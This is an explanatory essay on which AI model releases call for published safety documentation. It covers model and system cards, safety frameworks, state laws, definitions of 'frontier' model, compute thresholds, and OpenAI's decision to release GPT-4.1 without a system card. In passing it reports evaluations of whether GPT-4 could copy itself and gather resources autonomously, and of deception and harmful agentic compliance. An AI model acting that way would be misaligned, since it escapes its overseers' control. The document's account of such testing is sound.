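# Which AI model releases require full safety documentation

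## Safety reports and the question of when one is due

Companies that build large AI models often publish a document with a new model that describes what the model can do, which dangers they tested for, what the tests found and which safeguards they put in place. The largest developers, among them OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google and xAI, all publish such documents, but a given release may come with tens of thousands of words, a short supplement to an older report, or nothing. Developers and their critics disagree about how much documentation each release calls for. Reports take staff time and expose a model's flaws, and detailed ones can also reveal training methods and data sources to competitors, as Mamirov, Azmain and Wang point out in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025). When a developer publishes nothing, outsiders cannot check whether it tested the model or what it tested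 for.

### Model cards and system cards

The model card is the older format. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), after researchers had found that commercial face-recognition systems already in use made more errors on darker-skinned women. They wanted every released model to come with a record of one or two pages, with nine sections ranging from basic details (developer, date, version, licence) through intended uses and test data to results, ethical considerations and caveats. The results were to be split by groups such as age, race and sex, so that prospective users could see where the model failed. The two worked examples were a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that scores comments for toxicity, and two pages seemed enough partly because each model did only one task.

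The developer was to use the "model version" field in that template to state which version the card described and how it differed from earlier ones, so that readers could match a known bug to the right version. Each card therefore describes one version of a model, and a new version makes the old card at least partly out of date.

However, a product includes more than its model. In *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues (2022) proposed "System Cards" that would describe the components of a whole system and how they interact. Meta, their employer, tried the idea on Instagram's feed ranking. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) explains that the same image classifier may flag harmful posts in one product and help choose recommendations in another, so a card on the classifier alone leaves out much of what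 happens to users. Meta also acknowledged that such systems change constantly, and suggested time stamps to show readers how old a card was.

OpenAI applied the format to a large language model when it appended a system card to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It credited both earlier formats and counted use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse as parts of the system under review. The card still covered bias, but it added weapons, cybersecurity and a preliminary test, run by the Alignment Research Center, of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own. The conclusion was that it probably could not yet do so. More than 50 outside experts took part in the testing. OpenAI excluded image input and custom fine-tuning, in which a customer trains the model further on its own data, from the card.

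A system card, the term OpenAI and Anthropic use, is a developer's safety report on a model as deployed, including its safeguards. A model card, the term Google uses, is today usually a shorter, standard document on a model's uses, limits and test results. The *Model cards* page from Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, describes them as "simple, structured overviews". Google DeepMind puts the full results for its most powerful models in separate safety reports and only summarises them in the cards.

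System cards can be much longer than model cards. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 model and system cards, and the system cards averaged about 30,700 words. But the two terms are used loosely. The *Grok 4.20 System Card*, which xAI published in April 2026, is eight pages long, and xAI calls it "this model card" on the first page. It contains what a reader would look for in either kind of document, including refusal rates, tests of deception, and scores on questions relevant to biological weapons and hacking. Some of the figures are unflattering. Grok 4.20 complied with almost none of the harmful requests in chat, but its violation rate was 30 percent on AgentHarm, a test that asks a model to carry out tasks such as fraud or harassment step by step.

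### Safety frameworks and transparency reports

People often confuse two other kinds of document with these cards. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, when it tests, and what it does in response to the results. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, identifies levels of capability at which a model could pose severe risk without mitigation, and commits the company to protocols for detecting when a model reaches them and to plans for mitigation. A framework covers many models, and a card reports the results of applying it to one of them. OpenAI, for instance, published the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) together with a scorecard under its own framework. The framework's rules at the time allowed OpenAI to deploy a model only if its risk score after safeguards was "medium" or lower.

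Laws in California, New York and Illinois require a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a covered model. California's law requires little from most of the developers it covers. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, the report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the model's supported languages and output types, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer may include all this in a system card or model card, though a far shorter document than the system cards that Campsie and colleagues counted would presumably also comply.

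### How a model reaches the public

Developers train a language model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word from a very large body of text. In post-training, they use example answers, human ratings or automatic rewards to make the model follow instructions and refuse certain requests. xAI also describes a stage between the two, "mid-training", aimed at particular knowledge and skills. Post-training alone can change a model's risks considerably. For the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI compared an early version fine-tuned to follow instructions with the launch version, which it had also trained to be harmless. It found the launch version much safer in most cases.

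A snapshot is a dated version of a model saved during training. Snapshots of a model share a product name but differ in their weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. The choice of snapshot affects what a safety report is evidence of. For Grok 4.20, xAI gave outside evaluators an early snapshot but reported its own results on the final deployed version unless it noted otherwise. The outside results therefore apply to the released model only to the extent that the two versions are similar.

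Companies release models through several channels. Programmers use an API, which lets their software send requests to the model, while the general public uses an app such as ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company released three GPT-5.6 models through its API on 9 July 2026. On the same day, OpenAI began offering the strongest of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, in ChatGPT, but only on eligible paid plans.

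The model behind a name can also change. The forum post *Gpt-3.5 / 4 model documentation Nov 7 2023 still has inaccuracies about "snapshots"* (2023) reproduces OpenAI's documentation from late 2023. The name "gpt-3.5-turbo" then pointed to a June 2023 snapshot, and OpenAI planned to switch it to a November snapshot on 11 December. Programmers using that name would then get a different model without changing their code. In May 2026 OpenAI likewise updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API without changing its name.

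Developers also release variants, which are smaller, cheaper, faster or higher-effort versions within the same model family. A higher-effort version uses more computation on each answer. GPT-4.1, for example, has a "mini" version that OpenAI lists as smaller and faster, and a still cheaper "nano". One way to make a small model is distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger one. The small model can acquire the larger one's behaviors along with its skills. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes a "hidden heritage problem", in which people who build on a model cannot tell whether its way of refusing requests came from an earlier system.

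Any of these steps could serve as a trigger, the condition that obliges a developer to evaluate a model or to publish a report on it. A rule might apply at the end of pretraining, when the first outside customer gets access, or to every new snapshot or every variant, and the number of reports would differ enormously depending on the choice. Developers have settled on partial answers. OpenAI often writes an addendum, a short supplement to an earlier system card that reports only what differs. The *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), for example, covers the addition of image generation to an existing model. Google tends to issue a new card for each variant, but a new card can rely heavily on an old one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for acceptable uses and for more on known limitations.

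### Three questions in one

Rules about safety reports usually apply when a developer releases a new model of a certain class. California, for example, requires a report from a developer "deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an existing one, where "frontier" loosely means the most advanced models. A report is therefore due only if the model is in the covered class, the developer has released it, and it has changed enough to count as new. To explain a missing report, a developer needs to argue only that one of these conditions was not met.

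A hypothetical case shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a developer published a full system card in January for its flagship model, K, whose training used more computing power than the threshold in California's law. In May it trains K further on computer code and offers the result, K-Code, to a few hundred paying API customers as a "preview". K-Code is better than every rival at programming but worse than two of them at most other tasks.

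K-Code is in the covered class by computing power, since California counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, but its overall ability is not at the frontier. Customers are building products on it, so it has very likely been "deployed" in California's sense, which covers making a model available to third parties for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer that counts only general availability as a release would disagree. K-Code has new weights and a new level of programming skill, although much of what the January card reported may still hold. A critic could therefore say that K-Code is a frontier model, has been released and is new, and the developer could deny all three, without either getting a fact wrong.

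In real disputes, the developer usually relies on one of the three questions. OpenAI relied on the first when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because, as Fortune reported, it said the model was "not a frontier model". Google said in the same article that it would release a fuller report "once per model family". This bears on the third question, because later models in a family could go without a full report of their own. A governance expert quoted in the article objected that fine-tuned versions can behave very differently from the model they started from.

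### Testing a model and publishing the results

A developer can have a duty to evaluate a model, a duty to publish the results, both or neither, and arguments about missing reports often confuse the two duties. Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates the difference. A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had gone through internal development evaluations and "assurance evaluations" before release, and that a report was "forthcoming". The company first gave that answer on 2 April 2025, and a week later it had still not published a model card. If the statement was accurate, Google had tested the model but failed to publish the results. But nobody outside the company could confirm the statement or find out how the tests had gone.

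A missing card does not necessarily mean that a company skipped the tests. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) audits the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators for evaluations related to child safety and sexual content. Midjourney and several others had no public card, and the paper explicitly warns against reading that as a lack of safeguards. Google's Imagen 4 and Veo 3.1 had cards, but neither card reported an evaluation in any of the categories that the audit checked. A published document is some evidence of testing, but only on the points where it gives results.

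California's statute also separates the two duties. A large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments for models it deploys. For models it uses only internally, it must send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months, and the law exempts those summaries from public-records requests.

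## Relative and absolute meanings of "frontier model"

Whether a model needs a report usually depends on whether it counts as "frontier", a word people use in two senses. In the relative sense, a frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most capable models existing at the time. In the absolute sense, it is one that exceeds a fixed threshold, such as an amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), regardless of what other models exist. Companies and governments used the relative sense in the voluntary pledges of 2023 and 2024, while lawmakers have mostly preferred the absolute one.

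Anyone who writes a relative definition has to decide whether to compare the new model with all models in the world or only the developer's own, and whether equalling the best of those models is enough. The main pledges differ on both points.

### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed with the Biden administration to the commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report was to include the safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

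The words "within scope" matter because, where the commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text explains this as more powerful than any released model, and gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples. A new model therefore has to exceed every developer's released models. The Washington think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out within days that a model exactly as capable as GPT-4 would be exempt, and that narrower systems seemed to be exempt too. The word "overall" also excludes a model like the hypothetical K-Code, which leads only at programming.

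The meaning of "current" is less clear. It could refer to July 2023, when the companies signed, or to the day a company releases a model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) interprets the commitments as applying only to the next generation of models, which is compatible with either reading.

The two readings now give very different results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original GPT-4 scores 125.8, and GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of the models OpenAI released in April 2025, scores 130.9. If the bar stayed where it was in July 2023, the pledge covered even that small model, along with most of what the same companies have released since. If the bar moves, the pledge covers only models that set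 a new record. The moving bar seems the more natural reading of "frontier", and Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* treated the clause as a definition of frontier models in general. But the pledge's wording does not rule out a fixed bar, which would be an absolute capability threshold.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and the scope clause changed. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applies to models "overall more powerful than the current most advanced model" that the company itself has produced. This change matters most for companies behind the leaders. Under the July wording, such a company could release a much better model every year without ever having to produce a report, because none would beat the best model in the industry. The September wording covers each new flagship the company releases.

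Under the September wording, however, whether a model is in scope can depend on the order of releases. Anthropic signed the July text, but its February 2026 releases illustrate the problem. It released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 twelve days later. Sonnet 4.6 scores 153.4 on Epoch AI's index, well above the 149.6 of Claude Opus 4.5, which had been Anthropic's best model until that month. But Opus 4.6 scores 155.6, so Sonnet 4.6 was not Anthropic's most powerful model when it came out. If Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.6 first, both models would have been in scope.

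The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published in October 2023, is for organisations developing "the most advanced AI systems" and asks them to publish transparency reports for "all new significant releases". This wording is very close to the White House promise, but omits the word "public". "Most advanced" implies a comparison with other systems, presumably everyone's, but the code does not specify which systems to compare against, how close to the top a system must be, or whether it must match or exceed the others. A developer with the world's fifth-best model could therefore argue either that the code covers it or that it doesn't.

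In May 2024 the UK and South Korean governments announced further commitments at a summit in Seoul. The first sixteen companies to sign included xAI and several developers outside the United States. According to AGORA's unofficial copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a general-purpose model or system counts as frontier AI if it is highly capable, handles many kinds of task and can "match or exceed" what the most advanced models can do. Like the July 2023 wording, this definition compares a model with all others, but it also covers a company that only catches up with the leader, which the earlier wording did not.

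Even so, several signatories probably released few models that met the definition. The French company Mistral AI signed in Seoul, and its Mistral Medium 3, from May 2025, scores 135.3 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 147.1 for OpenAI's o3, from the month before. The companies also promised less about individual releases in Seoul. They affirmed that they would "publicly report model or system capabilities", but the text has no equivalent of the promise to do so for every new significant release. They may also withhold details of how they carry out their commitments if publishing them would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

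### The compute thresholds

Lawmakers in California, New York and Illinois defined a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). This threshold doesn't depend on how a model compares with others, so a model above it is a frontier model in these states even if dozens of better models exist.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold and uses it as a presumption. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk. The developer can contest this, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, which is almost the same wording as in Seoul. So the EU's underlying idea is relative, and the compute figure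 is a practical substitute for it. The developer's main duties are to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and keep documentation for regulators, rather than to publish a full report.

For a standard language model, engineers estimate pretraining compute with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which is also Epoch AI's estimate. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

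Under California's statute, developers must count the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modifications. A model can therefore exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations after its first release. For example, if a developer trains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations and adds 3.5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning over the following year, the total is 1.05 × 10^26. Whether the developer must then produce a new report depends on what "substantially modified" means.

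Compute used for synthetic data is harder to count. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) raises the case of a large model that generates training data for a smaller one. The preamble to the EU's AI Act lists generating synthetic data among the activities to count, along with pretraining and fine-tuning, but it does not settle whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the larger one. California's definition does not mention synthetic data. Two careful lawyers could therefore reach different totals for the same model.

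Experiments raise a similar difficulty, because a developer may run many trial versions before the final training run. Epoch AI's estimates cover only the final run. California's wording refers to the original training run, so it apparently excludes experiments too. Excluding them makes counting easier, but the official total can then fall while a company's spending on development rises.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

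OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. It was the company's largest model, and for a few hours OpenAI also described it as not a frontier model. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter article from the time of the release, quotes the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model" from the first version of the system card, and reports that the version linked from the launch announcement did not contain it. Kowatek's *OpenAI unveils GPT-4.5 ‘Orion,’ its largest AI model yet*, a repost of a news report, likewise has OpenAI removing the line hours after the release. The Verge quoted the passage at greater length. It gave two reasons: the model had no "net-new frontier capabilities" compared with earlier reasoning models, and it did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most "preparedness evaluations", OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. (Reasoning models work through a problem at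 length before answering.)

Both reasons are relative and compare GPT-4.5 with OpenAI's own products. That resembles the September 2023 wording, although OpenAI had signed the July text, which compares a model with the whole industry. OpenAI also ranked models partly by dangerous capability, whereas the White House clause refers to overall power, which can produce a different ranking. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* calls the model "our largest and most knowledgeable model yet" and describes it as more general-purpose than the company's reasoning models, which focused on science and mathematics. Someone who gave enough weight to breadth of knowledge could have called GPT-4.5 the most powerful model overall.

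OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4.5 at launch, even though it said the model was not frontier. The card rated the model's risk as "medium" for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "low" for cybersecurity and autonomy. It reported no significant increase in safety risk compared with existing models. Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI said GPT-4.1 had no report because it was not a frontier model.

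GPT-4.5 was clearly a frontier model by compute. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 3.8 × 10^26 operations, almost four times the American threshold. But it scores 137.6 on the capabilities index, lower than the 142.7 scored by o1, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier.

GPT-5, by contrast, took the lead on the index with a score of 150.0 when OpenAI released it in August 2025, but Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 6.6 × 10^25 operations, about a sixth of GPT-4.5's and below the American line. Epoch AI classes this estimate as "speculative", so the exact figure is unreliable. The ranking is more reliable. In its 2025 article, Epoch AI said GPT-4.5 very likely used more compute than GPT-5, though the exact numbers were uncertain.

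A company might use less compute for a better model because post-training methods have improved. Until recently, developers used about 100 times as much compute to pretrain most language models as to post-train them. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to get better results from additional post-training, which led to reasoning models. Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a developer using these methods could match a model that cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

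OpenAI could in principle have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI, it did not because post-training at that scale would have required more experiments and high-quality data than OpenAI had time for, with Anthropic ahead in coding and customers expecting GPT-5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You suggests that OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's coding as a disaster because it thought the model was worse than a smaller one from Anthropic. This is informed guesswork about OpenAI's motives, but it fits the scores.

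Epoch AI also thought that GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute had grown from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It expected the dip in training compute to be temporary, with GPT-6 probably using more than GPT-4.5.

The table applies the tests to five models, using Epoch AI's estimates of compute and its index scores.

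| Model | Released | Training compute | Confidence in estimate | Index score | Took the lead on release? | Above 10^26? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 125.8 | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Likely | 137.6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 | Yes | No | Yes |
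| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | Likely | 149.7 | No | No | No |

GPT-5 was one of several such cases. Epoch AI reported in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models since GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Three times GPT-4's compute is about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If these estimates are roughly right, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed most of the best models released in those two and a half years.

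### How many models a strict relative test covers

A test that requires a model to beat every other released model would also miss many models. Epoch AI counted 17 models that took the lead on its index from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, through June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. The index covers 168 models released since the start of 2023, so the test would pick out about one in ten of them.

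A strict test picks out some surprising models. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and a smaller version, o1-mini. Because o1-mini scores 136.6 and o1-preview 135.9, o1-mini held the lead for 96 days, and a strict test would have required a report only on o1-mini. GPT-5 lost the lead after 61 days, when OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro with a score half a point higher. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader and acknowledges that some of these differences are within the margin of error. A test that required a statistically significant improvement would cover even fewer models.

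Whether a model passes the strict test can depend on the hour of its release. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex both came out on 5 February 2026, and both scored higher than every model released before that date. Opus 4.6 scored 0.3 points lower than GPT-5.3 Codex, so it was more powerful than any released model only if Anthropic published it first.

Developers would also have to apply the test without Epoch AI's scores, which are retrospective and shift a little as it adds benchmarks and models. A company deciding whether to write a report before launch has its own test results and whatever its competitors have published, but it may not know what a rival will release that week.

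The Seoul wording avoids some of these problems, because a near tie counts as a match. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scores 161.0, and GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader at the time, scores 161.3, so Claude Fable 5 falls outside the July 2023 clause (if the bar moves) but well within the Seoul definition. However, the Seoul text doesn't define how far behind a model can be and still match, so a developer that wants to avoid the label can choose a small margin. A margin of about three points would also have admitted GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which seems sensible. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so three points correspond to roughly eleven weeks of progress. A margin of ten points would admit models more than eight months behind.

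### Which sense is better for deciding on reports

One argument for the relative sense is that a model that can do things no earlier model could may bring risks that nobody has studied, so a full report on it is worth the most. A model that only matches what others have offered for a year adds less risk, since anyone who wants to misuse it could use the older ones. The relative sense also needs no updating as models improve. Outsiders can also check capability claims after release by running benchmarks, but they usually cannot check compute claims.

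But this argument assumes that the earlier models were themselves safe and well documented. A second model with the same skill in biology may refuse dangerous requests less reliably, and only tests on that model would reveal this. The relative sense also lets the capability level that escapes scrutiny rise every year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores almost the same as GPT-5 did when GPT-5 led the world, but by April 2026 the top score was more than eleven points higher, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro was not frontier in the relative sense. A model at that level could presumably still cause the same harm in April 2026 as in August 2025. Epoch AI expects, in its *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, that any capability that appears at the frontier will be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. One can use this finding to argue either that late models add little risk or that whatever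 the first report missed will soon be available to everyone.

The relative sense covers updates to older models even less well. A company may keep updating a popular model long after better ones exist, and none of those updates would count as frontier releases, however many people use the model.

The absolute sense has practical advantages. A developer plans its training runs months ahead and knows roughly how much compute they will use, so it can schedule tests and a report before it knows how good the model will be. A competitor's release cannot change whether a model qualifies. Companies behind the leaders are covered as soon as they train at sufficient scale, and a regulator with access to company records can verify how much compute was used without deciding which benchmarks matter.

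One objection to a compute threshold is that it measures the resources used to train a model, while the reason for wanting a report is what the model can do. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 show how much the two can differ. Lowering the threshold to the EU's 10^25 operations helps in that case, since GPT-5 was well above it, but also covers models that were never close to the most capable. Mistral Large 2 used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and its November 2024 version scored 128.7 when the leading model scored 136.6. The lower threshold also narrowly excludes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose score would have been within half a point of the lead in the summer of 2025. Distilled models can be highly capable with still less training compute of their own.

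For critics outside the company, the bigger weakness is that training compute is hard to verify, because developers rarely publish it. Epoch AI lists no compute figure for GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, three of the strongest models on its index, and its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. If a developer says that a model is below 10^26, a regulator may be able to check this, but a journalist or an independent researcher generally cannot.

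## GPT-4.1 and the claim that a non-frontier model needs no system card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 through its API on 14 April 2025, along with two smaller versions, mini and nano, and published no system card for any of them. OpenAI spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model, so there won't be a separate system card". TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* appeared the day after the launch and included replies from two critics. OpenAI relied on this classification and did not claim that the release was only a preview or that GPT-4.1 was merely an update of an older model.

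### What OpenAI claimed for the model

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API*, is mostly about coding, following instructions and handling long inputs. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in existing software, GPT-4.1 completed 54.6 percent of the tasks and GPT-4o completed 33.2 percent. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems because it could not run them, and counting those as failures lowers GPT-4.1's score to 52.1 percent. GPT-4.1 could take in up to a million tokens at once, compared with 128,000 for GPT-4o. OpenAI also claimed a new record of 72.0 percent on a test of questions about long videos, and recommended the GPT-4.1 models for building agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user independently.

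The table gives some of the scores from the post, in percent. OpenAI ran o1 and o3-mini, its reasoning models, at their high-effort setting.

| Test | Subject | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 54.6 | 33.2 | 38.0 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
| Aider polyglot (diff) | Editing code in several languages | 52.9 | 18.2 | 44.9 | 61.7 | 60.4 |
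| MultiChallenge | Following instructions over a conversation | 38.3 | 27.8 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 39.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Difficult science questions | 66.3 | 46.0 | 69.5 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| AIME '24 | Competition mathematics | 48.1 | 13.1 | 36.7 | 74.3 | 87.3 |

GPT-4.1 beat GPT-4o on all five tests, but SWE-bench Verified was the only one where it beat every other model in the table. Even there, OpenAI seems to have overstated GPT-4.1's lead over GPT-4.5, which is 26.6 points in the text of the post but 16.6 according to the scores in the appendix.

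OpenAI clearly expected customers to switch to GPT-4.1. It priced GPT-4.1 at 26 percent less than GPT-4o for a typical query and announced that it would turn off GPT-4.5 in the API on 14 July 2025, because GPT-4.1 was similar or better on many important capabilities and much cheaper. OpenAI had published a full system card for GPT-4.5, but customers who replaced it with GPT-4.1 were using a model that had none.

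### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, OpenAI's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. OpenAI publishes a separate system card only for a frontier model.
2. GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model.
3. Therefore OpenAI will not publish a separate system card for GPT-4.1.

Amdo stated the second premise and the conclusion but not the first premise, that OpenAI publishes system cards only for frontier models. The conclusion depends on that premise, including the word "only". If OpenAI always published cards for frontier models, it could still publish them for other models too.

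The claim that GPT-4.1 was not frontier is fairly strong if "frontier" is used in the relative sense. OpenAI's reasoning models were well ahead of it in science and mathematics, and GPT-4.5 was slightly ahead in science. GPT-4.1's software and video results do not undermine the claim, because a lead in one or two areas is not enough under the White House commitments. The claim is hard to assess in the absolute sense because OpenAI did not say how much compute it used to train the model.

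The premise that only frontier models get cards is harder to defend. OpenAI was not following that rule in February, since it published a card for GPT-4.5 even though it briefly called that model not frontier. It could have adopted the rule in March or April, but Amdo does not mention a policy change in the statement as TechCrunch quotes it.

OpenAI ruled out a "separate" system card for GPT-4.1, which left open an addendum to the GPT-4o card, like the one it published when it added image generation to GPT-4o. OpenAI did not publish an addendum for GPT-4.1, though one would have taken much less work than a full card and would have told customers how the new model differed from the one most of them were using.

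OpenAI gave more reasons later in April, when a reporter asked it to clarify its policy. According to CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, a spokesperson pointed to two documents. One was a 2023 post on AI governance, from which CyberScoop quotes the same scope clause that appears in the White House commitments. This gives some support to the premise that a non-frontier model needs no system card, since OpenAI had promised reports only for models within that scope. But that promise was only a minimum, and OpenAI had gone beyond it with GPT-4.5.

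The spokesperson's other document was OpenAI's new safety framework, which concentrates on deployments with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" for severe harm that existing safeguards do not address. A non-frontier model could meet that test, because it could trail the leaders overall and still have a plausible chance of crossing a threshold in, say, hacking. The framework, Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is also dated 15 April, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4.1, and OpenAI described the launch of o3 and o4-mini as the first under that version. It may well reflect how OpenAI was already thinking, but it was not the published policy on the day GPT-4.1 was released.

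### Heidecke's reasons in May

On 14 May 2025 OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and made GPT-4.1 mini the default small model for all users, including those on the free plan. VentureBeat quotes Michelle Pokrass, who led post-training research at OpenAI, as saying that the company had intended to keep the model in the API "but you all wanted it in chatgpt". Releasing the model to the general public made the missing system card harder to justify, and Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, addressed the card's absence on X the same day.

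TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* quotes a post in which Heidecke wrote that GPT-4.1 "doesn't introduce new modalities or ways of interacting with the model ...". He concluded that the safety considerations, "while substantial, are different from frontier models".

This is a better argument than the April one because it includes reasons why a model below the frontier might need less documentation. A new modality, such as voice or image output, creates risks that text tests cannot detect. A more intelligent model may be able to do harm that earlier models could not. If a model has no new modality and is no more intelligent than earlier ones, much of what OpenAI had already published about its other models may apply to it.

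However, the comparison with o3 could not have been a public reason when GPT-4.1 came out in April, since OpenAI released o3 two days later. OpenAI presumably knew o3's results by then, and GPT-4.1 trailed o1 on most of the tests in the table anyway. Heidecke's reasons would also have exempted GPT-4.5, which added no new modality and did worse than o1 on most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. They also don't cover risks that depend on how a model behaves, since two models with the same modalities and intelligence can differ in how readily they help with a crime or encourage a delusion. Heidecke called the remaining considerations "substantial", which is a reason to publish something about them, even if the document differs from a frontier model's card.

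### The critics' replies

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, disputed that only frontier models need system cards. He told TechCrunch that the cards are the industry's "main tool for transparency" and for describing what testing a company did. If that is their purpose, customers need one for any widely used model, whether or not a stronger model exists. Adler acknowledged that no law then required the reports and that each company could decide when to publish one. His complaint was that OpenAI should keep its promises, including several it had made to governments about transparency.

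TechCrunch compares the April decision with two of OpenAI's earlier statements. Before the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, OpenAI called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability, and before the Paris summit of February 2025 it said that they give valuable insight into a model's risks. In both statements, as TechCrunch reports them, OpenAI praised system cards in general terms but neither limited them to frontier models nor promised one for every model. The statements make the April decision look inconsistent, but they don't show that OpenAI broke a promise.

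In a post on X that CyberScoop quotes, Adler wrote that people could reasonably disagree about whether a company needs to test fine-tuned models, and that it was better for OpenAI to remove a commitment than to keep it and not follow it. But he wanted the company to be "clearer about having backed off this previous commitment", an objection that would apply even if OpenAI's new rule were a good one.

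Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, also rejected the premise about cards, but for a different reason. He argued that GPT-4.1's better performance made a report more important, because a more sophisticated model can pose a higher risk. On this view, GPT-4.1 should be compared with GPT-4o, the model customers were using before, and it was a large step up. A defender of OpenAI could answer that o1 and GPT-4.5 were stronger in most respects and already had published cards, so GPT-4.1 added few new capabilities. That answer is convincing for science and mathematics but weaker for software engineering, where GPT-4.1 scored higher than both models and where greater skill could plausibly help attackers too.

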